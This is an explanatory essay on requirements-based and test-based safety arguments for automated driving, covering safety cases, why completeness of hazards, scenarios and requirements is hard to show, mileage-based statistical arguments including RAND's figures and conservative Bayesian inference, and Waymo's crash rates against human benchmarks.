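# Requirements-based and test-based safety arguments for automated driving, and why completeness is hard to demonstrate

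## Safety cases and the meanings of completeness

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human watching, for as long as it is on. Robotaxis and driverless lorries run on one. Makers design each ADS for only certain roads, speeds, weather and traffic, and engineers call these conditions its operational design domain (ODD). A lorry's ODD might include motorways and slip roads but exclude heavy snow.

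Before an automated vehicle goes into service, its maker has to argue that it is safe enough. UN News (2026) reported in June that new United Nations rules require manufacturers to demonstrate, using simulation, track testing and real-world trials, that an automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk. The argument can be based on tests, such as kilometres driven, situations handled and simulations run, or on requirements, with a written specification of safe behaviour and evidence that the vehicle meets it. Either way, the maker has to claim that something is complete, and that claim is much harder to support than the rest of the argument.

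The automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, in this field one that the vehicle's behaviour causes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, quote the definition of unreasonable risk in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics: a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A vehicle can therefore be safe under this definition and still kill someone. The maker needs an acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk or performance that counts as safe enough, such as a maximum number of injuries per million kilometres.

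Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that the vehicle meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that meeting them makes it safe in use. Suppose the vehicle is required to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and it does so on the track. It passes verification, but if it needs 60 metres to stop on a wet road, it will still hit people, and only validation can reveal this problem.

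### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adds that it should be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Test reports do not meet this standard without an explanation of how they bear on the safety claim.

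Safety engineers often diagram a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, published the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Context goes to the side, as do assumptions and justifications, which are ovals marked A and J. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and hollow-headed arrows mean "in the context of".

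Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give a small example about automated lorries that run between freight hubs. Such a lorry will sometimes find itself outside its ODD, because snow can start to fall when it is already on the motorway. It then has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance pulling over and stopping. In outline the argument runs like this:

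- Goal G1: the lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD.
  - Context C1: the ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.
  - Strategy S1: argue from monitoring of the conditions and enforcement of a response.
    - Goal G1.1: the ADS determines the current conditions correctly (one sub-goal for the type of road, another for snowfall).
    - Goal G1.2: the ADS recognises when those conditions lie outside the ODD. Evidence: solution Sn1.2.
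    - Goal G1.3: when the ADS recognises an exit, it carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre. Evidence: solution Sn1.3.

In the example, the engineers start from a generic pattern that has no G1.3. Without it, the lorry could measure the snow correctly, detect that it had left its ODD, and still drive on at full speed. The top claim would then be false even though both original sub-goals were true. The engineers notice this and add the claim, but a diagram with only G1.1 and G1.2 looks finished.

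SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. In the standard's teaching example, one strategy is to argue that the engineers have eliminated all hazards. Beside it is an oval with the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified", and the standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. The argument therefore depends most on a claim that the diagram does not support.

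Hawkins and colleagues handle this point in the argument differently. Their pattern for autonomous systems marks it with an "assurance claim point", where the maker must supply a separate argument that the identified hazardous scenarios are complete and correct. This keeps better track of the completeness claim, but the maker still has to find support for it.

### The two arguments as premises

A test-based argument infers safety from behaviour that somebody has observed on the road, on a track or in simulation. Stripped down, it has two premises and a conclusion:

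- T1. The vehicle did well in these tests.
- T2. The tests represent what the vehicle will meet in use. *(completeness claim)*
- T3. So the vehicle will do well in use.

A requirements-based argument infers safety from a set of safety requirements and evidence that the vehicle meets them:

- R1. If the vehicle meets these requirements, it is safe. *(completeness claim)*
- R2. The vehicle meets these requirements.
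- R3. So the vehicle is safe.

T1 and R2 can take years of work, but an assessor can check them in the records. T2 and R1 concern what is missing from the records. The maker can know that the tests are representative (T2) only if it knows the operational profile, the probability distribution of the scenarios that the vehicle meets in use. It can know that the requirements are sufficient (R1) only if it knows that they cover every way of causing harm that needs a requirement.

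The arguments also differ in logical form. The requirements-based argument is deductive, so if R1 and R2 are true, the conclusion follows. The test-based argument is inductive, so even a vehicle that did well in representative tests might have been lucky. The requirements-based argument has less of an advantage in practice, because engineers support R2 inductively. They can't establish by inspection that a vehicle brakes for every pedestrian, so they test it on some pedestrians (usually dummies) and generalise. The test-based argument also depends on requirements. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria, and "did well" in T1 has no meaning without those criteria, which come from requirements.

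Real safety cases therefore mix requirements-based and test-based arguments. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a case in which the maker presents a matrix of tests for each requirement, with a pass or fail for each test, and then shows how well the test scenarios cover the ODD. Loba and colleagues propose a harmonised structure with one argument about the development process and another about the product. The product argument uses both statistics on the vehicle's overall performance and criteria for particular scenarios. Mixing the two approaches is sensible, but the maker must still justify the claims that the matrices cover all the requirements that matter and that each matrix contains the right tests.

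### Five senses of completeness

People in the field say "complete" about at least five different things:

1. Hazard completeness: the engineers have identified every hazard.
2. Scenario completeness: they have described every relevant scenario.
3. Requirement completeness: they have written every requirement that safety needs.
4. Test completeness: they have tested every requirement and every scenario.
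5. Argument completeness: the safety case has no missing step and no unanswered doubt.

Hazards come first because each identified hazard leads to a safety goal, and a missed hazard has none. A safety goal is a top-level requirement such as "the vehicle must not collide with pedestrians".

Scenarios are sequences of traffic scenes. A logical scenario gives ranges of values (a car cuts in 10 to 50 metres ahead, at 60 to 100 km/h), and a concrete scenario fixes each value. Engineers find scenarios by asking experts or by mining recordings of traffic. Neurohr and colleagues hold that experts cannot guarantee completeness, however systematic their method, partly because nobody can work through all the combinations in their head. Engineers who mine recordings assume that whatever matters shows up in them, and that somebody chose to record the right features in the right places. Completeness is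 easy to achieve with very broad classes, since "something is in the lane" and "nothing is in the lane" cover all of traffic. But as Neurohr and colleagues observe, a complete classification does nothing to reduce testing. The maker reduces testing by leaving classes out, and then needs an argument for each exclusion.

For requirements, the same authors ask whether the set covers every safety goal. They consider separately whether each requirement is correct and useful and whether the set is free of contradictions. The difficulty begins with what people want from a car but never spell out. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the intended function and the specified one. Human drivers fill this gap with common sense. An ADS takes over the driver's decisions but not the driver's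 understanding of context, so the specification has to state more of the intended function.

Complete testing is impossible because even a single range of speeds contains infinitely many values. Engineers test speeds at intervals, so they can miss a failure that occurs between two tested speeds. They usually assume that small changes in a scenario produce small changes in behaviour. This assumption is questionable for learned perception software, because minor changes to an image can change how the software classifies it.

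Without its manoeuvre claim, the lorry argument was incomplete in the fifth sense, even though every claim in it might have been true. Burton and Herd, following earlier work on safety cases, sort possible doubts about an argument by whether they concern its stated context, its evidence, or its inferences. Doubts that remain are called assurance deficits, and the writers of a safety case are supposed to find them and show that they are too small to matter. Loba and colleagues warn that teams who collect evidence before formulating the argument tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. They cite the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft as a case where this bias contributed to disaster.

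### A ladder in the road

An invented case shows how these connect. A company is building a driverless lorry for motorways. Its engineers list the ways the lorry could cause harm, such as failing to brake for another vehicle, a person at a breakdown or a deer. Nobody thinks of objects that fall off vans, and one evening the lorry comes across a ladder lying in its lane.

Hazard completeness has failed, and the omission affects every later step because each depends on the hazard list. No safety goal covers loose objects. The scenario catalogue includes vehicles cutting in and deer crossing, but no scenario has a parameter for the height of an object on the ground. The perception team receives requirements to detect vehicles, people and animals at given distances, and it labels its training images accordingly, so the learned detector has not been trained to distinguish a ladder from road surface.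 The testers then test every requirement and every scenario, and the lorry passes. Finally, the safety case correctly states that the company has mitigated all identified hazards.

Each stage after the first is complete only relative to the stage before it. If the company verifies all 400 of its requirements, it will report 400 out of 400 even if the lorry needed a 401st. Loba and colleagues state that gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete testing. The York guidance follows the same order, moving from operating context to hazardous scenarios, then to a concept of safe operation, and finally to requirements and verification.

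Verification could not have caught the omission of lost cargo from the company's hazard list, because there was no requirement to check. An outside reviewer might have asked about lost cargo, or a trial lorry might have met a ladder on the motorway. Adding a test-based argument to a requirements-based one does not solve the problem if the company draws its test scenarios from the same hazard list as its requirements. The tests will then omit the same hazards, and thousands of passes will not provide an independent check for those omissions. Trials in ordinary traffic can provide one because they can expose the lorry to hazards the company did not list, but only those common enough to appear during the trials.

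The gap can also arise after hazard identification, even when the hazard list is sound. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical vehicle that passes a row of parked cars while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The analysts have identified the hazard (injury to vulnerable road users) and the safety goal (prevent collisions with them), but they have not specified occluded areas, the places where the vehicle cannot see and a person might be. The vehicle therefore stays in its lane, driving too fast to stop in time.

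An automated vehicle that does not account for pedestrians hidden from its view has a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. The hidden pedestrian is the triggering condition, the feature of a scenario that makes the shortcoming lead to hazardous behaviour. Both terms come from ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards of this kind. Once someone has seen the problem, the repair is straightforward. Developers can add occlusion to the vehicle's model of the world, require the vehicle to respond to people it cannot yet see, and label hidden areas in the training data.

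### Why the lists stay open

A more careful team of engineers would surely have thought of lost cargo, such as the ladder, but they would have missed something else. Public roads are an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify when the system is designed, because it is too complex, too unpredictable, or changing. The changes that Neurohr and colleagues describe include new types of vehicle and object, new traffic laws, and human drivers who alter their habits once automated vehicles are around them. A list that was complete when the engineers signed it could therefore be incomplete by the day of release. Narrowing the ODD helps, but the context remains open. The company can exclude snow, but it cannot usefully exclude motorways with ladders on them unless the lorry can detect the ladders.

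Burton and Herd divide the resulting uncertainty by its source. Some comes from the environment, which is complex and contains other people making their own decisions. Some comes from the observations, since sensors have limited resolution, a limited field of view, and noise. The rest comes from the technical system, which interprets those observations with algorithms, rules of thumb and learned models that may each be wrong or incomplete. The ladder can add uncertainty from all three sources because nobody foresaw it, it is thin and low and returns a weak signal, and the detector has no category for it.

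Together these produce what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. This uncertainty is in the minds of the people making the argument, and it can be large even when the vehicle is very good. Nolte and colleagues replace it with residual risk in their version of the model, reasoning that risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. They conclude that engineers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it, since uncertainty about the open world always remains. The change helps manufacturers, who have to compare a risk with an acceptance criterion, but it blurs the distinction between uncertainty in the argument and danger from the vehicle. An engineer who studies the lorry for another year and finds nothing wrong reduces the uncertainty without making the lorry any safer.

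### Listing everything and bounding the rest

If no list of hazardous scenarios can be complete, a safety case needs a different completeness claim. It can claim that the unlisted scenarios together add less than a stated amount of risk, rather than that every hazardous scenario has been listed. This claim could be true and well supported even if the list is missing some hazardous scenarios.

Burton and Herd supply the mathematics for seeing the difference. They write the demand on a learned component M as a contract. For every input i:

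if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions and G for the guarantee that the output must satisfy. No realistic learned component keeps such a contract for every input. So they replace it with a weaker condition:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

The probability that the guarantee holds, given the assumptions, must be at least the acceptance criterion AC, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD. If i is a scenario and M is the whole vehicle, these weights are the operational profile.

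But nobody knows the weights. Burton and Herd say that for automated driving the distribution can never be perfectly characterised, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. Some made-up numbers for the lorry show how bad the approximation can get. Suppose one kilometre in 100,000 has a loose object in the lane, the lorry hits every such object, and it otherwise fails once in 10 million kilometres. Over 10 million kilometres, it would meet 100 objects and fail 101 times. Tests built from the company's catalogue contain no loose objects, so they would give an estimate of one failure, which is about a hundred times too low. Running more tests from the same catalogue would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

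To bound the rest, let r be the rate of harmful events from listed scenarios, u the rate at which the lorry meets something hazardous and unlisted, and h the probability that such a meeting ends in harm. Then:

total rate of harm = r + u × h

Suppose the acceptance criterion is one harmful event per million kilometres and the listed scenarios account for 0.4, leaving 0.6 for everything unlisted. If every encounter with an unlisted hazard does harm (h = 1, the worst case), the company must show that such encounters happen less than once in about 1.7 million kilometres. Loose objects alone, at ten per million, would exceed that limit many times over. If the lorry drives cautiously enough around anything it does not recognise that only one encounter in ten does harm, the limit rises to one encounter in about 170,000 kilometres. The company can therefore reduce u by finding and listing more hazards,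 or reduce h by making the lorry cope better with unfamiliar ones, which does not require anyone to anticipate particular hazards such as ladders.

Loba and colleagues include both kinds of claim in their structure. For known hazardous scenarios, the maker estimates the risk, sets a target for tolerable risk and adds measures until the risk falls below that target. For unknown scenarios, the maker has to establish sufficient confidence that their residual risk will not violate any acceptance criterion.

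A serious objection to bounding is that nobody can assign a rate to things they have never thought of. Burton and Herd quote the economist Sheila Dow, who holds that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known with certainty. A partial answer is to treat "something hazardous that was not on our list" as a single outcome. This makes the range of outcomes complete by construction, and the company can count surprises during trials like any other event. The approach works if engineers recognise the surprises when they see them and if the trial roads resemble those where the lorry will run. A confidence interval around the count covers chance variation in a small sample, but not uncertainty about those two conditions, which are matters of judgement.

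They can also stop holding after release. Burton, then at the car supplier Bosch, concluded that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time and that makers must keep checking their assumptions in the field. Makers usually do this with a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the lorry that must stop in heavy snow, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring the rate at which it fails to detect snowfall. If the rate crosses the threshold, the company has to find out why, and may have to change the sensors, shrink the ODD, or rewrite the argument.

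## Arguing from distance driven

The simplest test-based argument relies on distance driven. The maker puts the vehicle into ordinary traffic, records how far it drives and how often it crashes, and infers the crash rate it will have in service. This needs no list of scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) classifies such driving as random testing, because the situations the vehicle meets are random draws from the operational profile. A lorry that drives far enough will therefore meet even situations nobody listed, such as a ladder in the road, but the distance required is a problem for this argument.

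### The zero-failure formula

Let r be the vehicle's failure rate per mile, where a failure is whatever the maker counts (crashes, injuries or deaths). Assume every mile carries the same risk and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − r)^m, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rm).

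If the true rate were r, a clean run of m miles would be a piece of luck with probability e^(−rm). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the maker has to drive until that luck has a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−rm) = 1 − C

m = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the vehicle must drive three times the average distance between failures that the maker wants to beat. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives

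m = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

or about 440 million kilometres. Less severe outcomes need far less driving. Burton works a German example in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020): to show an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, a vehicle must drive 11.6 million kilometres without one.

The 95% figure means that a vehicle exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test by luck one time in twenty. A vehicle that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers, because that chance also depends on how likely that was before the test.

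A single death during the test raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. The test also puts people at risk, since a vehicle that was only as safe as human drivers would be expected to kill three people over the 275 million miles.

### RAND's billions of miles

The 275 million figure became famous through a 2016 report from RAND, an American research institute. When Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the sum, Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million autonomous miles behind it. They asked three questions, which have very different answers:

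| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All nine figures are for 95% confidence. The last row comes from a formula for comparing a vehicle's true rate λ with the human rate H:

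m = λ × ( (z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ) )²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that it detects a real improvement. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842 and the required distance is 11.3 billion miles. For 50% power, z₂ is zero and the distance is 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give both figures, and the one cited as "5 billion miles for a 20% improvement" describes a trial that would miss the improvement half the time.

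The gap H − λ is squared in the denominator, so proving a small improvement requires an extremely long driving distance. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to prove.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) wrongly describes the 5 billion miles as free of fatalities. In RAND's calculation, a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, few enough to distinguish its fatality rate from a human rate that would produce 54.

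Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND's formula relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, and concludes that typically only millions of miles are required. The objection is fair for very safe vehicles. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is absurd because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. But RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles still holds, because the approximation works well enough with 43 expected deaths. The two conclusions differ mainly because Young considers fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, which can be much safer than human drivers, whereas RAND's fleet is only slightly safer.

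Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their vehicles were safe just by driving them. By their estimate, a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months. The 11 billion would still take more than 50 years, but a developer needs that many only if its vehicles are barely better than human drivers.

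### The same problem in aviation

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem two decades earlier. Their usual target for life-critical software is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which by the zero-failure formula requires 3 billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not avoid it either, as some had hoped it would. The versions' failure probabilities multiply only if they fail independently, and no experiment can establish that at such low rates. Because a test-based argument was infeasible, aviation moved towards a requirements-based one. NASA concluded that developers of such software have to use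 the most rigorous methods available, by which it meant mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even where engineers might be able to build a good enough system, they often cannot demonstrate that it is good enough. A clean record proves little by itself. If an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, then after m miles without a failure the chance of another m miles without one is only a half.

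Testing can more easily show that cars meet their safety target, because the target is less strict than aviation's. Human drivers' death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the rate allowed by the aviation target. Fleets of thousands of cars can accumulate enough hours to test against the human rate, but they could not have accumulated the hours Butler and Finelli needed for the aviation target.

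### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats every mile as equally risky, although driving on a foggy night is riskier than driving on a clear morning. The calculation is still valid if the test miles are a fair sample of the miles in service, because r is then the average over good and bad conditions. The mix of conditions has to stay constant.

Independence is harder to get. Cars in one fleet run the same software and share the same weather, so a city-wide power cut or an ice storm affects all of them at once. If a blackout that disables the traffic lights happens once every five years, a fleet that drives 275 million miles in 16 months will probably never have encountered one, and doubling the number of cars over the same months would provide no more evidence about blackouts. RAND's hypothetical 100 cars would have driven through a dozen winters to reach their total. A large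 modern fleet covers the same distance in one or two, so those miles contain fewer independent trials of events whose frequency depends on time rather than distance.

Rare events are another problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. If a vehicle had 10,000 different weaknesses, each causing an average of one death per trillion miles, together they would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers. Over 275 million miles the maker would see about three deaths, each from a different cause, and repairing all three weaknesses would remove only 0.03% of the risk.

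The formula still holds in this case, because it bounds the total rate whatever makes up that total. But we can't assume that finding and fixing a fault makes the vehicle much safer. The tail can also be heavy in severity. Driving without a fatal crash puts an upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes, but that rate counts a crash that kills one person the same as one that kills a coachload of people.

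The remaining assumptions are that the software and the area of operation do not change, but makers change both all the time. Burton states that, strictly speaking, the distance count starts again from zero after every change to the function or its environment.

### Letting earlier evidence shorten the distance

The zero-failure formula does not account for what the maker learned about the vehicle before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An engineer starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as the vehicle covers more miles. With few or no failures, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who chooses one for convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

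In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues develop a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to state only a partial belief, which is confidence θ that the vehicle's true rate is at or below an ambitious engineering goal ε. The rate also has a lower bound, because some failures, such as burst tyres, happen regardless of the software. Countless prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a record without failures, this prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, the rate the maker wants to beat. An unacceptable vehicle is hardest to detect when its rate is only just above p.

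The calculation is easiest in odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, and after m miles:

odds after driving = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)m)

Suppose p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs to multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The classical figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

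A strong prior reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles, but the maker has to justify it. It is hard to justify being 90% sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than people before it has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues think such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, that stops the vehicle when something goes wrong. Engineers could verify this subsystem by conventional means. To put a number on the confidence, they would look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults, and then lower the estimate to be cautious. Simulation tests without failures could increase the confidence.

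I expect the historical record to be the main difficulty, because few comparable systems exist to count. A stop function also cannot respond to a hazard it fails to recognise. The prior therefore depends on the requirements behind the subsystem being complete, which is hard to demonstrate.

The method also cannot support a claim better than ε, however far the vehicles drive without a death. If deaths occur at a rate close to the claimed bound, the required distance grows sharply. To support a claim of being 20% better than human drivers after 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for Bayesian inference with a flat prior.

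### What the Waymo fleet has shown

RAND's pessimism was about test fleets, and the strongest answer to it is a commercial one. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways, where it has driven too little so far:

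| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the numbers of Waymo crashes (roughly 183, 80 and 3), assuming the human benchmark is exact. They account only for random variation in those counts.

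The benefit varies by type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The smaller reduction makes sense because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier peer-reviewed version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles.

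These are a company's figures about its own product, so outside work matters. In July 2026, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless operators had to report almost any contact, including a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

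Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for the driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

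### How much the human benchmark matters

The human crash rate is the least reliable number in these comparisons. Waymo raises the police figures for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's injury benchmarks match those of Teoh and colleagues almost exactly once the same 32% correction is applied to both. In San Francisco, however, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27, or about 1.9 after correction. Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo drives mostly in the dense city, but geography probably doesn't fully explain a more than threefold difference. Teoh and colleagues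 found all police-reportable crashes only 35% lower in San Francisco, a result that Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests may come from inconsistent reporting.

Even so, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below the uncorrected figure of 1.27, so the conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower still holds. The size of the advantage there is much less certain than a published figure of 90% makes it look.

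Robotaxis also distort the comparison because they often drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless crashes from several operators involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes of comparable severity. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone on board, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are down by 82% as well. That seems to me a good reply, and it makes the airbag figure more trustworthy than the injury figure.

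Streetsblog USA's headline complaint is that the human driver is too low a standard. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. No public data give the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, so nobody can compute their crash rate directly. If their rate of serious crashes were half the average, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be about 90% instead of 95%. The objection is stronger as a view about what society should demand than as a reason to doubt the comparison.

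A more troubling problem is that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. The sample includes 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, its former rival, that met the police-reporting standard, but outsiders can't turn that count into a rate without the mileage. The good results therefore come from one company, which chose to publish its data.

### Deaths

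The data are therefore enough to determine whether this fleet does better than the average driver on city streets for injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes, but not for deaths. Waymo counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" but publishes no separate comparison for them because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

Waymo may be close to having driven enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice RAND's figure because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, and because city streets differ from the road network as a whole. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. They found none,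 but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no more than one, we could conclude with 95% confidence that their rate was below the human one. Two would fall just short of that confidence level. This relies on the rough assumption that the IIHS benchmark suits Waymo's present mix of cities. Even so, the "hundreds of millions of miles" that RAND said were needed are no longer a reason to dismiss the question.

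### New software and new cities

Waymo pools its 271 million miles across many software releases, since splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. The pooled data are a fine measure of what the service has done for road safety, but using them as evidence about next month's release requires the extra premise that the new version is no worse than the old ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter, and holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them.

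An alternative is to fit a curve to the improvement so far and extrapolate. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this with 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. In the 2020 paper, they recommend using such curves to plan tests but warn against basing safety decisions on them. An update can make a vehicle worse, and a trend fitted to past updates cannot be relied on to predict this.

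They also work out what the extra premise is worth. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough under the strong prior to show that it is at least as safe as people. The maker now releases version B:

- If it is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles.
- If it is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own.
- If it is 80% sure, B needs about 170 million.

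The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that A needed from scratch because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about B. For A, the assessor was 90% confident that the vehicle had met a very ambitious goal. For B, the assessor is only 80% confident that it is no worse than A, and in the least favourable case the other 20% consists of versions just bad enough to fail. Raising that confidence from 80% to 99% would reduce the required driving by 150 million miles, so the main task is to show that the update broke nothing, and driving is a poor way to show that.

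The same figures apply when a service moves from one city to another. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 with no crash causing serious injury or death, which its page gives as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had none about 15% of the time. The data for lesser injuries are much stronger, at 0.81 per million miles for Waymo against 6.44 for human drivers. For serious injuries and deaths, confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta still comes mainly from data in other cities. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

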